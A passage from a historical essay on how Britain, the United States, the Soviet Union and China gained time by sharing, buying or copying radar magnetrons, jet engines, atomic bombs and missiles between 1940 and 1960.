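The cavity magnetron avoids this problem. It is a copper block with a round central chamber and a ring of smaller holes, called cavities, that open into it. A heated rod down the centre gives off electrons, and a high voltage pulls them towards the copper. A magnet bends their paths, so they whirl around the rod and sweep past the openings. This makes the cavities resonate with radio waves, much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle makes it hum. The waves push the electrons into bunches that rotate in step with them, and gain energy from the electrons they slow down. A wire loop in one of the cavities carries the power out. The size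 of the cavities sets the wavelength, and the solid copper conducts the heat away.

John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, first ran their cavity magnetron on 21 February 1940. The laboratory apparatus had wax seals and a large electromagnet. The British General Electric Company, unrelated to the American firm, developed it into a version that an aircraft could carry. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, the company's Wembley laboratory heard of the device in April and tested a sealed version with a permanent magnet on 29 June. The laboratory also gave it a larger cathode, the rod that emits the electrons, after learning from French research.

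| Device | Wavelength | Power |
|---|---|---|
| American magnetron from the firm RCA, 1934 | 9 cm | 2.5 watts |
| Valves planned for an American radar, 1940 | About 40 cm | About 2 kilowatts |
| Randall and Boot's first magnetron, February 1940 | 9.8 cm | 400 watts, continuous |
| Wembley magnetron shown in America, October 1940 | 10 cm | 10 kilowatts, in pulses |

The figures for the planned American valves are derived from Brittain's comparison, in which the British device had about five times their power and four times their frequency. The RCA magnetron was six years old by 1940, so it is not a fair measure of what American firms could have built that year. But it had been one of the best sources of such short waves available to the US Army's radar laboratory, which decided in 1936 that magnetrons were too weak to detect aircraft and turned to longer wavelengths.

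The magnetron was an American invention. Albert Hull of General Electric (GE) built the first in 1916, and several American laboratories had experimented with them since. The Americans were therefore followers who had trained people and working factories but lacked a solution to one problem.

### From one sample to mass production

Bell Telephone Laboratories tested the British magnetron on 6 October 1940. Its engineers X-rayed the device and found eight cavities, although the drawings showed six. They cabled Eric Megaw, the valve expert at Wembley, who remembered ordering twelve prototypes, ten with six cavities, one with seven and one with eight. The mission had taken the one with eight, and nobody had had time to change the drawings. Bell decided to copy the sample. Bell could find the discrepancy because it had the device as well as the drawings, and could resolve it by asking Megaw,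 which a spy could not have done.

By mid-November Bell had made several copies, less than five months after Wembley tested its sealed version and about two months after the Americans first saw it.

A radar set needs much more than a magnetron, and the Americans had to develop most of the rest. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in October 1940 with about thirty staff, many of them university physicists. An aircraft had room for only one radar antenna, so the sensitive receiver needed protection each time the transmitter fired. James Lawson, a physicist and radio amateur, did much to solve this problem in the first few months. By early 1941 the laboratory had a radar small enough to fit in aircraft, according to Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission*.

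The laboratory had nearly 4,000 staff by August 1945. It put magnetrons into more than a hundred radar systems, and American factories are usually credited with making over a million magnetrons during the war. The United States spent more than two billion dollars on developing and producing radar.

German night bombing of Britain had made the work urgent, but the raids were largely over before the new radar sets were in production. The sets later helped aircraft find surfaced submarines and guided bombers and night fighters. The SCR-720, a night-fighter radar that both air forces used, entered service in 1944. The laboratory also built six long-range warning sets, which reached Europe in 1944 and tracked German V-1 flying bombs from up to 200 miles away. American engineers had copied the magnetron in weeks, but these two systems took more than three years to reach the front.

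From the autumn of 1943 the laboratory kept a branch of about a hundred people in England, next to the main British radar establishment. Its engineers accompanied new equipment into combat zones, fixed faults there and reported them to the designers. By this time the Americans were teaching the British as well as learning from them.

Brittain gives no estimate of how much time the gift saved. The Americans might soon have developed a similar magnetron themselves, because researchers in at least twelve countries had studied magnetrons before 1939. Two engineers in Leningrad had built one with cavities drilled in a copper block, which gave up to 300 watts at about 10 centimetres, and published the results in 1940. But an English translation appeared only in 1944, and the US Army had given up on such short waves four years before the British arrived. A saving of a year or two seems plausible,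 but there is no firm way to choose between that and a few months.

### The Whittle engine

In the Whittle engine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine before it shoots out of the back. The turbine drives the compressor, and the jet pushes the aircraft forward. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on the idea in 1930 and first ran an engine in April 1937. The British government took little interest until 1939. In May 1941 his engine powered Britain's first jet flight, although a German jet had flown in August 1939.

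The Americans had the industry to build jets but had not thought them worth building. *Lighting the Flame*, an Air Force history (Young 2002), traces this partly to a 1923 government study, which concluded that jet propulsion would never be of practical value. That conclusion rested on an assumed aircraft speed of about 250 miles an hour, at which jets waste fuel, and researchers accepted it for more than a decade. In June 1940 General Henry Arnold, who headed the Army's air arm, also told his staff he wanted only aircraft that would be ready within two years at most.

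Arnold changed his mind in England in April 1941, when he watched Whittle's engine push an aircraft along the ground. He had known of the British work since the previous September, and the Tizard Mission had mentioned jet propulsion, but with few details. Young writes that Arnold was stunned by how far the British had got. By late summer he had permission to build the engine in the United States, on condition of strict secrecy. He chose GE because it had long experience with turbosuperchargers, which use a turbine in an engine's exhaust to compress the incoming air. The established aircraft-engine firms were busy making piston engines, and he suspected they would resist something so different.

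GE Aerospace recounts that one of Whittle's engines crossed the Atlantic crated in a bomb bay, with drawings of a newer model, the W.2B. The engine reached the company's factory at Lynn, Massachusetts, on 1 October 1941.

| Event | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle engine or drawings arrive | – | 1 October 1941 |
| First engine runs | 12 April 1937 | 18 April 1942 |
| First jet flight | 15 May 1941 | 1 October 1942 |

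The United States lagged Britain by five years at the first jet engine run and by less than seventeen months at the first flight. Whittle had needed four years to get from the first run to the first flight, while GE and Bell Aircraft, which built the airframe, needed under six months. This comparison exaggerates how much the transfer helped them, because a lack of money also slowed Whittle. His company had raised only about $30,000 by the spring of 1937 and had to rebuild its first engine from leftover parts.

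Some of the drawings GE received were incomplete, and the British had not settled many details of the design, according to Jones (2013) in *Frank Whittle's W2B Turbojet*. GE also had trouble with bearings that burned up. Whittle spent several weeks near GE's factory in Lynn in 1942, where he met with the engineers and, by GE's own account, helped them find the fault. Britain also supplied the heat-resistant nickel alloy from which GE made its first batch of suitable turbine blades.

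Access to an inventor could be of little use to a firm that did not take his advice. The British government had given the W.2B to Rover, a car maker, and Rover and Whittle quarrelled. The engine did not reach its intended thrust until Rover skewed the turbine blades by five degrees, a change it adopted in March 1943, almost two years after Whittle proposed it. Rover also had few experienced engineers, and its contract forbade it to change the airflow design, while GE was free to depart from Whittle's drawings. Jones observes that the engines the two countries eventually put into production had the same thrust, 1,600 pounds. By that measure, GE did as well as the British firms that had worked alongside Whittle.

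The W.2B was also harder to pass on than most of what the allies shared. Jones contrasts it with the Merlin, a piston engine already in service, which the American firm Packard mass-produced from finished drawings. The W.2B was so new that the Americans had to keep up with changes to its design, and the British sent them the minutes and reports of a committee on jet engines. British firms had shared little with each other before then. In September 1941 Ernest Hives, who managed Rolls-Royce, remarked that with so much going to America "we might at least give it to one another".

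The first American jet, the Bell P-59, was underpowered and was never used in combat. The Army halved its order and used the aircraft for training, and Bell built 66 in all. A better fighter, the Lockheed P-80, had a different British engine in its prototype, and pilots were still running service tests on the production model in October 1945. The United States lagged by well under two years in first flights, but it did not have a jet ready for combat before the war ended.

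Nobody seems to have carefully estimated how much time Whittle's engine saved, but American projects already under way offer a rough guide. A government laboratory hoped to fly a simpler kind of jet, with a piston engine driving the compressor, in 1943. Lockheed started on an ambitious turbojet in 1940, but it never got beyond development. GE also had its own engine design, which became a success in 1946. These dates would fit a saving of one to four years. The lower end is more likely if news of German jets would soon have prompted Washington to act anyway, and the upper end if American engineers would still have had to solve the same problems alone. Whittle's success also encouraged the government to support the other projects, so their dates are an imperfect guide to what would have happened without his engine.

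For both devices, a demonstration seems to have mattered as much as the technical details. American officials had heard about jets but largely ignored their own engineers' proposals, and American radar researchers had given up on magnetrons. A working sample showed people who could order production that the device could work. Because an ally had supplied it openly, they did not have to spend a year wondering whether it was a trap, as Moscow had with the first British reports on the bomb.

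### British scientists and the American bomb

At first Britain passed its atomic research to America, but the Americans then overtook the British. In 1940 Cockcroft found the American project smaller and less advanced than the British one. In August 1941 the Americans proposed a joint project, but British officials did not reply. In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that the British lead was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have nothing to bargain with. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 merged the two projects, with Britain as the junior partner.

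British scientists then went to Los Alamos, where they worked on the bomb itself. They included Peierls, Frisch, Fuchs and William Penney, a mathematician who later led the design of the British weapon. The British learned much less about other parts of the project. They had no experience designing the large reactors that made plutonium, and the Americans kept them out of the work on polonium, a radioactive element in the device that started the chain reaction. However, a joint laboratory in Montreal gave British scientists practice with small reactors and with separating plutonium from uranium.

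The sharing ended soon after the war. The McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, forbade passing restricted atomic information to any other country, including allies. While Congress was debating the bill, the authorities arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, for spying for the Soviet Union. His arrest helped make the law stricter. British scientists still in America lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

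Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. Its designers had helped to build the American bomb and followed the Nagasaki design as closely as they could, while the Soviet designers had only stolen descriptions to work from. Britain also had plenty of uranium from its joint wartime purchases with the United States, but the Soviet Union had been severely short of it. This comparison might suggest that knowledge did not limit the speed of a bomb programme, an idea that the dates allow us to test roughly.

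| Interval | Soviet Union | Britain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, counted from the government's decision | August 1945 | January 1947 | 17 months |
| Decision to first production reactor | 34 months | 45 months | 11 months |
| First production reactor to test | 14 months | 24 months | 10 months |
| Test | August 1949 | October 1952 | 38 months |

Nearly half of Britain's lag behind the Soviet Union comes from its later decision to make a bomb. That estimate favours the British programme, because ministers had approved a reactor and a plutonium plant in December 1945, more than a year before the formal decision. Measured from that approval, Britain started only four months after the Soviet crash programme and took two years longer to get a production reactor running. On either measure, most of the remaining delay came before Britain had any plutonium for a bomb.

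Money and priority partly explain the pace of the British programme. It spent about £108 million between 1946 and 1953, or roughly £14 million a year, compared with about £600 million a year for defence. Ministers chose plutonium over enriched uranium largely because it was cheaper. In October 1946, a committee was about to reject a uranium enrichment plant because of its cost when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and insisted on building it. Stalin had put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the Soviet project. In Britain, Penney first asked for 220 staff, but by mid-1948 he found he needed nearly 500, which meant taking people from other military research.

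But the delay was also partly because the British did not know enough about producing plutonium. They first planned to cool their reactors with water, as the Americans did, but could not find a site they thought safe enough. They then considered helium, but the McMahon Act prevented the Americans from supplying it for weapons work, so they settled on air. Workers were already cutting the graphite blocks for the reactors when Walter Zinn, an American reactor physicist, visited in 1948 under a limited exchange agreement. He told the British how radiation distorts graphite, and they changed the layout as a result. The reactors still produced less than planned because of errors in the original calculations. The first plutonium metal from the separation plant, in March 1952, was too impure for a bomb.

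The plutonium arrived just in time. The frigate HMS Plym took the bomb assemblies on board on 5 June 1952, before Penney had enough plutonium for a core, and the core followed by air. His team might have missed their deadline had they not improved the design to need 15 per cent less plutonium. Their knowledge of the bomb therefore saved some time, by reducing the amount of plutonium the reactors had to produce.

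It is not clear, however, that work on the bomb's design was far ahead of plutonium production. The factories delivered the first explosive lenses in 1952, and the plant that extracted polonium started work only that June. The designers may have timed their work to when they expected plutonium, or they may have needed all that time. The British case therefore supports only the conclusion that having helped to design a bomb did not let Britain test one quickly, because it still had to learn how to make plutonium and pay for the plants. It is harder to say whether Britain would have been slower without its Los Alamos veterans. They surely spared Penney's team many experiments, but there is no accepted estimate of how many months they saved.

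Britain's fielding lag was even longer. The air force received its first atomic bombs in November 1953 but had no aircraft that could carry them, because the new bombers had always had lower priority than the bomb. The first suitable bombers arrived in February 1955, nearly ten years after the United States had used the weapon in war.

A gift of finished bombs would have avoided most of these delays. After the Soviet test in 1949, the Americans offered to set aside bombs in the United States for British use if Britain ended its own programme. The British instead proposed a full exchange of information and American bombs stored in Britain under British control, which would have armed them well before their target date of late 1952. Several American officials and senators opposed this. Then, in February 1950, British authorities arrested Fuchs, who was working at Britain's atomic research establishment,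 and the proposal failed.

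## Case history: postwar jet engines and missiles

In August 1946, the month the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American atomic research, Rolls-Royce signed a contract to sell jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers had a copy running about a year after the first deliveries. In November 1950, fighters with copied British engines entered combat in Korea. By 1960 the Soviet Union had also copied a German rocket and an American air-to-air missile, and China had copied a Soviet rocket.

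The copyists in these cases had a finished engine or missile. They could take it apart, weigh the pieces and analyse the metal, which nobody could do with Fuchs's description of the bomb. But they still had to work out how the original factory had made the parts.

### The sale of the Nene and the Derwent

The Nene and the smaller Derwent V descended from Whittle's engines and had centrifugal compressors, in which a spinning wheel throws the air outwards. German engineers preferred axial compressors, which push the air straight back through many rows of small blades. An axial engine is slimmer and can be more efficient, but in the 1940s it was harder to make reliable.

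According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, Moscow ordered twenty of the engines in the spring of 1946 without any earlier inquiry and warned that a refusal would damage relations and end British hopes of buying Soviet timber. Britain was deep in debt. The Air Ministry told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that it was not worried about selling its best aircraft, because Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and expected to stay several steps ahead of any customer.

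Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, disagreed. He warned Attlee that the Soviet Union might be producing copies in as little as three to five years, and at one meeting he burst out, "How mad we are!" He had reason to worry, because Soviet engineers were then copying American B-29 bombers that had made emergency landings in Siberia. Attlee still felt he had to approve the sale.

A. R. W. Low, a junior minister in the Conservative government that followed Attlee's, gave the fullest official account of the decision to export the engines when he attacked it in Parliament (Hansard, 23 June 1953). The Soviet Union had also asked for the right to manufacture the engines, but Attlee's ministers refused and classed the manufacturing rights as secret. They held back export licences for the engines for several months on security grounds, gave way in the autumn under Soviet pressure, and stopped further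 exports in March 1948. The Labour government explained that refusing a licence would have gone against its general export policy (Hansard, 6 December 1948). Both engines were by then on the "open" list, so anyone could publish their performance, though the drawings remained secret.

Sources disagree about how many engines Britain delivered. In Hansard for 22 November 1948, the minister of supply gave a total of 55 and said that Rolls-Royce had received permission to sell ten Nenes in September 1946 and fifteen more in March 1947. An earlier answer, in Hansard for 13 July 1948, mentions two contracts, signed in August 1946 and March 1947. Placha Hetman (2020), in *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, lists ten Derwents that left England in March 1947, then twenty Derwents and fifteen Nenes that reached Murmansk in November. This list lacks only the first ten Nenes. With them, the figures agree:

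| Contract | Nenes | Derwents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1946 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| March 1947 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Both | 25 | 30 | 55 |

The division of the Derwents between the contracts is inferred from the delivery dates, but it matches the twenty engines in Moscow's first order. Flight International's report of the 1953 debate gave 35 Nenes, but Hansard has 25, so the magazine's figure is probably a misprint. The date of the first delivery is less certain, because Low put it in December 1946 while the 1948 answer placed all the deliveries in 1947.

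### Copying the engines

The Soviet Union also sent the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist to tour the factories of British aviation firms in December 1946. Klimov stayed until February. Their report drew attention to Nimonic 80, the nickel-chromium alloy that Rolls-Royce used for turbine blades. On 15 February 1947, before most of the engines had arrived, the Soviet government secretly decided to copy them without a licence.

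The turbine blades were the hardest part. The Derwent's turbine turned 15,000 times a minute in gas at about 850°C. At that speed, a blade 20 centimetres from the shaft pulls outwards with a force about 50,000 times its own weight. Hot metal slowly stretches under such a load, a process called *creep*, until the blade scrapes the casing or breaks. Chemical analysis shows which metals an alloy contains, but its resistance to creep also depends on how the manufacturer melts, casts and heats it.

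Soviet metallurgists found a substitute that withstood the temperature but crept much faster. Placha Hetman reports that the factories rejected more than 30 per cent of the blade castings, and that blades in finished engines grew longer and damaged the turbine.

Some of the trouble came from changes to the original design. Klimov's team simplified the Derwent's fuel system and replaced its ten combustion chambers with nine larger ones. The fuel then burned unevenly, and the chambers cracked. The copy, called the RD-500, first ran on 31 December 1947 and passed a 100-hour state test in September 1948. It gave 11 per cent less thrust than the Derwent, burned more fuel and seldom lasted the intended 100 hours between overhauls. Building one took 20,000 hours of labour at first and 4,700 by March 1949.

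The Nene became the RD-45, which had similar faults at first. Klimov then enlarged its combustion chambers and turbine and raised the airflow from 41 to 45 kilograms a second. The resulting VK-1 gave 26.5 kilonewtons of thrust, nearly a fifth more than the Nene's 22.2. But it weighed 872 kilograms instead of 726, so its thrust per kilogram was almost exactly the same as the Nene's.

Soviet engineers had worked on jets for years before they copied foreign engines. Mark Harrison, in *The Market for Inventions*, counts thirteen major Soviet jet projects between 1932 and 1946. Only two had produced workable engines by 1946, one of them a turbojet by Arkhip Lyulka. Harrison argues that Soviet specialists could hardly have brought foreign engines into production, and then improved them, without this background. The designers' files from those years contain no sign that they knew more about foreign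 jets than the press had reported. Placha Hetman writes that Soviet intelligence did obtain documents on the British engines, which may be true of the later 1940s. If so, the purchased engines do not fully explain how the Soviets made their copies.

### The MiG-15

Mikoyan's bureau designed the MiG-15 around the Nene and gave it swept-back wings, which delay the sharp rise in drag near the speed of sound. It first flew on 30 December 1947, probably with an imported Nene, although Placha Hetman says the engine was a Soviet copy. The first Soviet copy of the Derwent ran only the next day, and according to Low a MiG-15 prototype still had a Rolls-Royce engine in July 1948.

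By October 1949 the fighter had reached Soviet squadrons, and factories were producing a nearly exact copy of the Nene in quantity. Bevin's estimate of three to five years proved too long, since a copy existed within about a year of the first delivery and was in service within three. Smithsonian magazine puts Soviet output in 1950 at more than 200 MiG-15s a month.

On 8 November 1950 an American F-80 and a Soviet MiG-15 fought what the Federation of American Scientists' *mig 15* calls the first all-jet dogfight. The F-80 won, but it was 100 miles an hour slower in level flight. Only the American F-86 could match the MiG. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who headed the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet engine was "superior to any jet engine we have today".

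British intelligence examined captured engine parts. According to Hansard, the government said on 21 November 1951 that the parts came from copies of the Nene, some with increased thrust. On 28 November it added that every engine examined so far had been of the Nene type, though few wrecks had fallen where United Nations forces could reach them.

The size of the Soviet lag depends on the milestone used. The Nene first ran in 1944, so the Soviet Union was more than three years behind Britain in engines. But it was ahead of Britain, which had sold it the Nene, in fielding fighters with that engine. Britain's first, the naval Attacker, did not enter service until 1951, and its first swept-wing fighters entered squadrons in 1954.

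### How much of the lead the sale removed

Duncan Sandys, the minister of supply, gave the official estimate in Hansard for 27 April 1953 that the sale had reduced Britain's lead in such engines by about two years. Low explained the figure in June, saying that Britain had been about five years ahead in 1946 and that by 1949 the lead had shrunk to three years or less "in this type of engine". Meanwhile, Britain had developed other types.

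Both ministers were attacking political opponents, who had their own interest in denying the harm. Emanuel Shinwell, a former Labour defence minister, said intelligence experts had told him the opposite of what the government was saying about the MiG's engines. Another Labour member said experts at the Ministry of Supply had thought the Russians could learn nothing new from the British engines. The captured copies make that hard to believe. The government rejected a Conservative councillor's story that improvements made in British factories appeared in Soviet engines within a month.

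The calculation also assumes that the lead would have stayed at five years without the sale. The sale saved one year if Soviet engineers would have narrowed the lead to four years on their own, and three years if the lead would have grown to six.

The engines already under development in the Soviet Union provide a better test. Soviet factories were producing copies of two German wartime engines, the Jumo 004 and the BMW 003, but these were too weak for the new fighter and wore out quickly. The nearest rival to the Nene was the Jumo 012, a larger German design. *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine*, by Sobolev and Khazanov, describes how a plant on the Volga developed it with German engineers, who arrived on 3 November 1946. In 1947 the plant employed about 2,500 people, including 662 Germans, and had received more than 1,000 railway wagons of German equipment.

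Five prototypes of an improved version, the 012B, were ready in the summer of 1948. In one, a compressor bearing failed in the twenty-eighth hour of a test, and after repairs cracks appeared in the turbine blades. Late that year the engine underwent its 100-hour state test, but a blade broke in the ninety-fourth hour. By then Klimov was bringing the copied Nene into production. The two engines had practically the same thrust, but the German 012B weighed one and a half times as much, so the authorities cancelled it.

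Without the Nene, engineers would presumably have strengthened the blades and repeated the test, perhaps passing it in 1949. They did turn the same design into a turboprop, a jet engine that drives a propeller, which passed a 100-hour state test around 1950. The copied Derwent had passed in September 1948, so these dates suggest the sale saved between several months and two years on the engine. The fighter might have needed longer, because an engine 50% heavier than the Nene would have added about 360 kilograms to an aircraft that weighed roughly five tonnes, and Mikoyan would have had to design it differently.

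Soviet designers had two other options. Lyulka's first turbojet was not good enough for the new fighters. History Commons' *Recent Intelligence on Russian Engines*, an undated paragraph marked secret, describes an axial engine that the designer Alexander Mikulin built and tested in 1946–47. It was meant to produce 6,000 pounds of thrust, compared with the Nene's 5,000, but its parts kept failing. According to the paragraph, Mikulin probably abandoned it when the Nene became available.

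A saving of one to two years for the MiG-15 therefore seems plausible, with the official estimate at the upper end of that range. The fighter had been in squadrons for only thirteen months when it first fought in Korea, so even a one-year delay would have made it scarce that winter, and a two-year delay would have kept it out of the fighting that winter.

The purchase could not save much more time because it left Soviet industry with one of the slowest tasks, learning to make turbine blades that lasted. Soviet metallurgists had to do this whichever engine the country chose. The Germans on the Volga also had trouble with turbine alloys. When they replaced a German alloy with a Soviet one in an uprated BMW 003, the engine could run for 100 hours at ordinary thrust but no more than 25 at full thrust.

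The sale may also have delayed Soviet work on axial engines. George Wigg, a Labour member, suggested this in the 1953 debate, and Low said the suggestion was unjustified. The cancellation of the 012B and the apparent end of Mikulin's project suggest that Wigg was partly right. But the delay cannot have been long. The German group moved to turboprops, and Mikulin moved to an engine with 10,000 pounds of thrust. At Moscow's 1954 May Day parade, Western observers saw large bombers whose axial engines appeared more powerful than the Avon, Britain's most closely guarded jet engine.

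### The V-2 and the R-1

In October 1946, Soviet forces put more than 2,000 German specialists and their families on trains to the east in a single operation. The engineers on the Volga were among them. About 150 of the specialists worked on rockets, and their task was to help the Soviet Union copy the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany had first flown successfully in October 1942 and used against Paris and London from September 1944.

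The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen for about a minute and then coasted. Gyroscopes kept it on course by moving vanes in the exhaust, and the engine shut down when the missile reached the right speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the greatest distance a coasting missile can travel is

range ≈ v² / g,

where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration of gravity. At 1.6 kilometres a second this gives about 260 kilometres, and the climb under power adds to it. The V-2 had a range of about 300 kilometres. Its engine gave some 25 tonnes of thrust, while the strongest liquid-fuel engines that Soviet designers had built during the war gave between one and two.

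American troops reached the main V-2 factory, near Nordhausen, in April 1945. They shipped home the parts for about a hundred missiles before handing the area over to Soviet forces in July. Wernher von Braun, who had led the German programme, and more than a hundred colleagues went to the United States. The Soviet Union got the remaining parts, some of the production equipment and mostly less senior people. Helmut Gröttrup, a specialist in guidance and control, was the most prominent of them. For more than a year, Soviet engineers in Germany worked with Germans to reconstruct missing drawings and assemble missiles.

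In October and November 1947 the Soviets fired eleven V-2s, built largely from German parts, at Kapustin Yar, a new range in southern Russia. When an early missile flew far off course, two German specialists traced the fault to vibration that disturbed the guidance signals, and suggested an electrical filter that fixed it. As with Whittle's visit to GE, someone who understood the device could find a fault that was not apparent from the drawings.

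The R-1 was a copy of the German V-2, made by Soviet factories from Soviet materials. The first launch, in September 1948, failed, but another R-1 flew successfully on 10 October. The army accepted the missile in November 1950. The Soviet Union was about six years behind Germany at both the first successful flight and entry into service.

Materials again took up much of the time. Boris Chertok, a Soviet guidance engineer who had worked at Nordhausen, recalled that the V-2 contained 86 kinds of steel and that in 1947 Soviet industry could supply equivalents for only 32. Other metals, rubber and seals were similarly short. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, wanted to go straight to a better missile, but the leadership insisted on a close copy. That decision may have slightly delayed the next missile, but it gave dozens of factories a fixed standard. When a part failed, they knew the design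 could work and the fault was in their own manufacturing.

The Soviet Union already had people who could use the V-2. Harrison counts seven major Soviet projects in rocket propulsion before 1946. Korolev and the engine designer Valentin Glushko had worked on rocket aircraft until the secret police arrested them in the purges of the late 1930s. The arrests stopped rocket research completely, so part of the time the V-2 saved made up for time lost to the purges.

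Soviet designers began to move beyond the V-2 before the army accepted the R-1, their copy of it. The R-2 first flew in October 1950, two years after the R-1, and had a range of about 600 kilometres. According to the formula above, doubling the range requires about 40 per cent more speed. Korolev's team enlarged the tanks, raised the engine's thrust and made the warhead separate after the engine stopped. The rest of the missile could then be lighter because it no longer had to survive the fall through the atmosphere. The R-5 reached 1,200 kilometres in 1953, though it still used alcohol and liquid oxygen and an engine derived from the German one. The R-7, which flew its full intercontinental range in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, had a new engine and a different structure.

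Soviet designers therefore needed between two and nine years after the copy to produce an independent design, depending on how much resemblance to the original one allows. The Germans contributed little to this stage. The authorities kept most of them on an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, where they designed their own missiles without learning what Korolev was doing. None of these was built as designed, and the last important members of the group went home in 1953.

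The United States got the better share of Germany's V-2 engineers and parts, and flew its first V-2 in April 1946, eighteen months before the Soviet Union. But von Braun's first new American missile, the Redstone, did not fly until August 1953 and did not enter service until 1958. The Soviet Union had fielded the R-5, which had a longer range and carried a nuclear warhead, two years earlier. American commanders had bombers and overseas bases to attack the Soviet Union, so they needed a missile with a range of a few hundred kilometres less urgently.

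There is no accepted estimate of how much time the V-2 saved the Soviet Union. Without it, Soviet designers would probably have needed several years to move from engines of one or two tonnes' thrust to one of 25, so it likely saved more time than the Nene did. But Korolev preferred to skip copying the V-2, which suggests that by 1947 the time-consuming part was manufacturing.

### The R-2 in China

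The Soviet Union later gave the R-2 to China. In an October 1957 agreement, Moscow promised missiles, drawings, advisers and help towards an atomic bomb. Two R-2s arrived around the end of that year, and Soviet soldiers trained a Chinese unit to fire them. Chinese engineers called their copy the 1059 because they hoped to finish it by October 1959.

China had also gained an expert from the United States, Qian Xuesen, who had helped found American rocket research in California and had questioned von Braun in Germany in 1945 for the US Army. American authorities later accused Qian of communist sympathies, held him under partial house arrest for five years and let him leave for China in 1955. He then led the new Chinese missile academy. But most of its staff were recent graduates who had never seen a rocket, and Chinese factories lacked many of the materials needed to build missiles.

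Relations between the two governments soon broke down. The Soviet Union withdrew its promise of a sample atomic bomb in 1959, and in July 1960 it announced that it was recalling all its advisers, who had left by early September. On 10 September Chinese crews launched one of the Soviet R-2s with propellant made in China. On 5 November they successfully launched the first 1059, their copy of the R-2, just under three years after the samples had arrived.

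The launches came so soon after the advisers left that most of the useful help must already have arrived. The Chinese had received drawings, training and nearly three years of answers to their questions, which can teach more than a stolen or bought sample alone. The withdrawal did more harm to the next project, the DF-2, which was to be a Chinese design with about twice the range. The first one crashed in March 1962, about a minute after launch. The designers had lengthened the missile without properly allowing for how its long, thin body would bend in flight. The bending upset the control system, and parts of the engine were too weak. They ran extensive ground tests before the DF-2 flew successfully in June 1964.

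The Soviet R-2 flew ten years before the Chinese copy, and the R-5, with a range similar to the DF-2's, flew eleven years before the first successful DF-2. Soviet aid surely gave China its first missiles sooner, because China had no rocket industry in 1956. But the Soviet Union had supplied a missile it was already replacing, and China remained about a decade behind the Soviets in missiles of this kind.

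### The Sidewinder and the K-13

Two years before those launches, China had given the Soviet Union an American missile. In September 1958 Taiwanese fighters fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s over the Taiwan Strait, the first time guided air-to-air missiles had brought down aircraft in combat. By the usual account, one missile lodged in a MiG without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. Nikita Khrushchev complained in his memoirs that the Chinese took months to hand the missile over and that part of its guidance system was missing.

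The Sidewinder missile was unusually easy to copy. A detector in the nose sensed heat from a jet exhaust, and simple electronics turned the missile towards it. Small toothed wheels on the tail fins, spun by the airstream, acted as gyroscopes and kept the missile from rolling too fast. The missile had few moving parts, and its main sections came apart for storage and repair, so engineers copying it could work on each section separately.

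The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, about two years after the fighting over the strait and four years after the Sidewinder entered American service. Gennady Sokolovsky, who later headed the design bureau responsible for it, compared the captured missile to a university course in missile construction. Soviet engineers had already built the K-5, which followed a radar beam that the pilot had to keep pointed at the target, and were developing a larger heat-seeking missile for interceptors. They could probably have produced a small heat-seeker without the sample, but it is hard to say whether that would have taken two more years or five.

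The K-13 also had the weaknesses of the Sidewinder, which it copied. A pilot had to fire it from behind the target, and a target that turned sharply could escape. American engineers knew of these faults and were already improving the Sidewinder.

### From sample to copy to new design

The table gives the two intervals for each weapon. The K-13's first interval is somewhat too long by comparison because the copy is dated by its entry into service rather than its first successful test.

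| Sample and copy | Sample in hand | Copy works | Interval | Later design | Interval from copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derwent to RD-500 | March 1947 | December 1947 | 9 months | Mikulin's AM-3 axial engine, in flight by 1952 | About 4 years |
| V-2 to R-1 | Summer 1945 | October 1948 | About 3 years | R-2, 1950, or R-7, 1957 | 2 or 9 years |
| R-2 to 1059 | About December 1957 | November 1960 | Just under 3 years | DF-2, 1964 | Over 3 years |
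| Sidewinder to K-13 | Autumn 1958 | 1960 | About 2 years | R-60, mid-1970s | About 14 years |

Followers copied fastest when they already made similar things. Soviet factories were producing German turbojets when the Derwent arrived, but the Soviet Union in 1945 and China in 1957 had to create much of an industry before they could build a large rocket.

The last column is a poorer guide to ability. The R-60, a small missile for close combat, came long after the K-13, but the Soviet Union had designed air-to-air missiles before it saw a Sidewinder. It kept improving the K-13 because the missile was cheap and fitted its fighters. It replaced the Nene copies sooner because its bombers needed more thrust than Klimov could get by enlarging a centrifugal engine.

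## Comparative and statistical studies of copying

In the 1940s and 1950s, Soviet and Chinese engineers copied foreign engines and missiles within about three years of getting a sample. Those weapons were simple by later standards, and historians tend to remember the copies that worked. Other researchers have compared weapons from different periods, or measured how stolen technology or an ally's help affected whole industries.

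### Complexity and imitation

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitating an advanced weapon "no longer saves time or money" because weapons have become exponentially more complex since the late nineteenth century. A complex weapon has more parts that can interfere with each other, so its makers need more specialised experience, and stolen drawings supply a smaller share of what they need.

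The Gillis support the argument with two rivalries. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship with turbines and a uniform set of heavy guns, made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany soon built comparable ships. A century later, China tried to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter whose shape and coatings return very little radar energy. China had help from hacking, foreign components and decades of published science, but its lag was much longer than Germany's.

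| Weapon | Leader in service | Follower in service | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-gun battleship | Dreadnought, December 1906 | Nassau, October 1909 | Just under 3 years |
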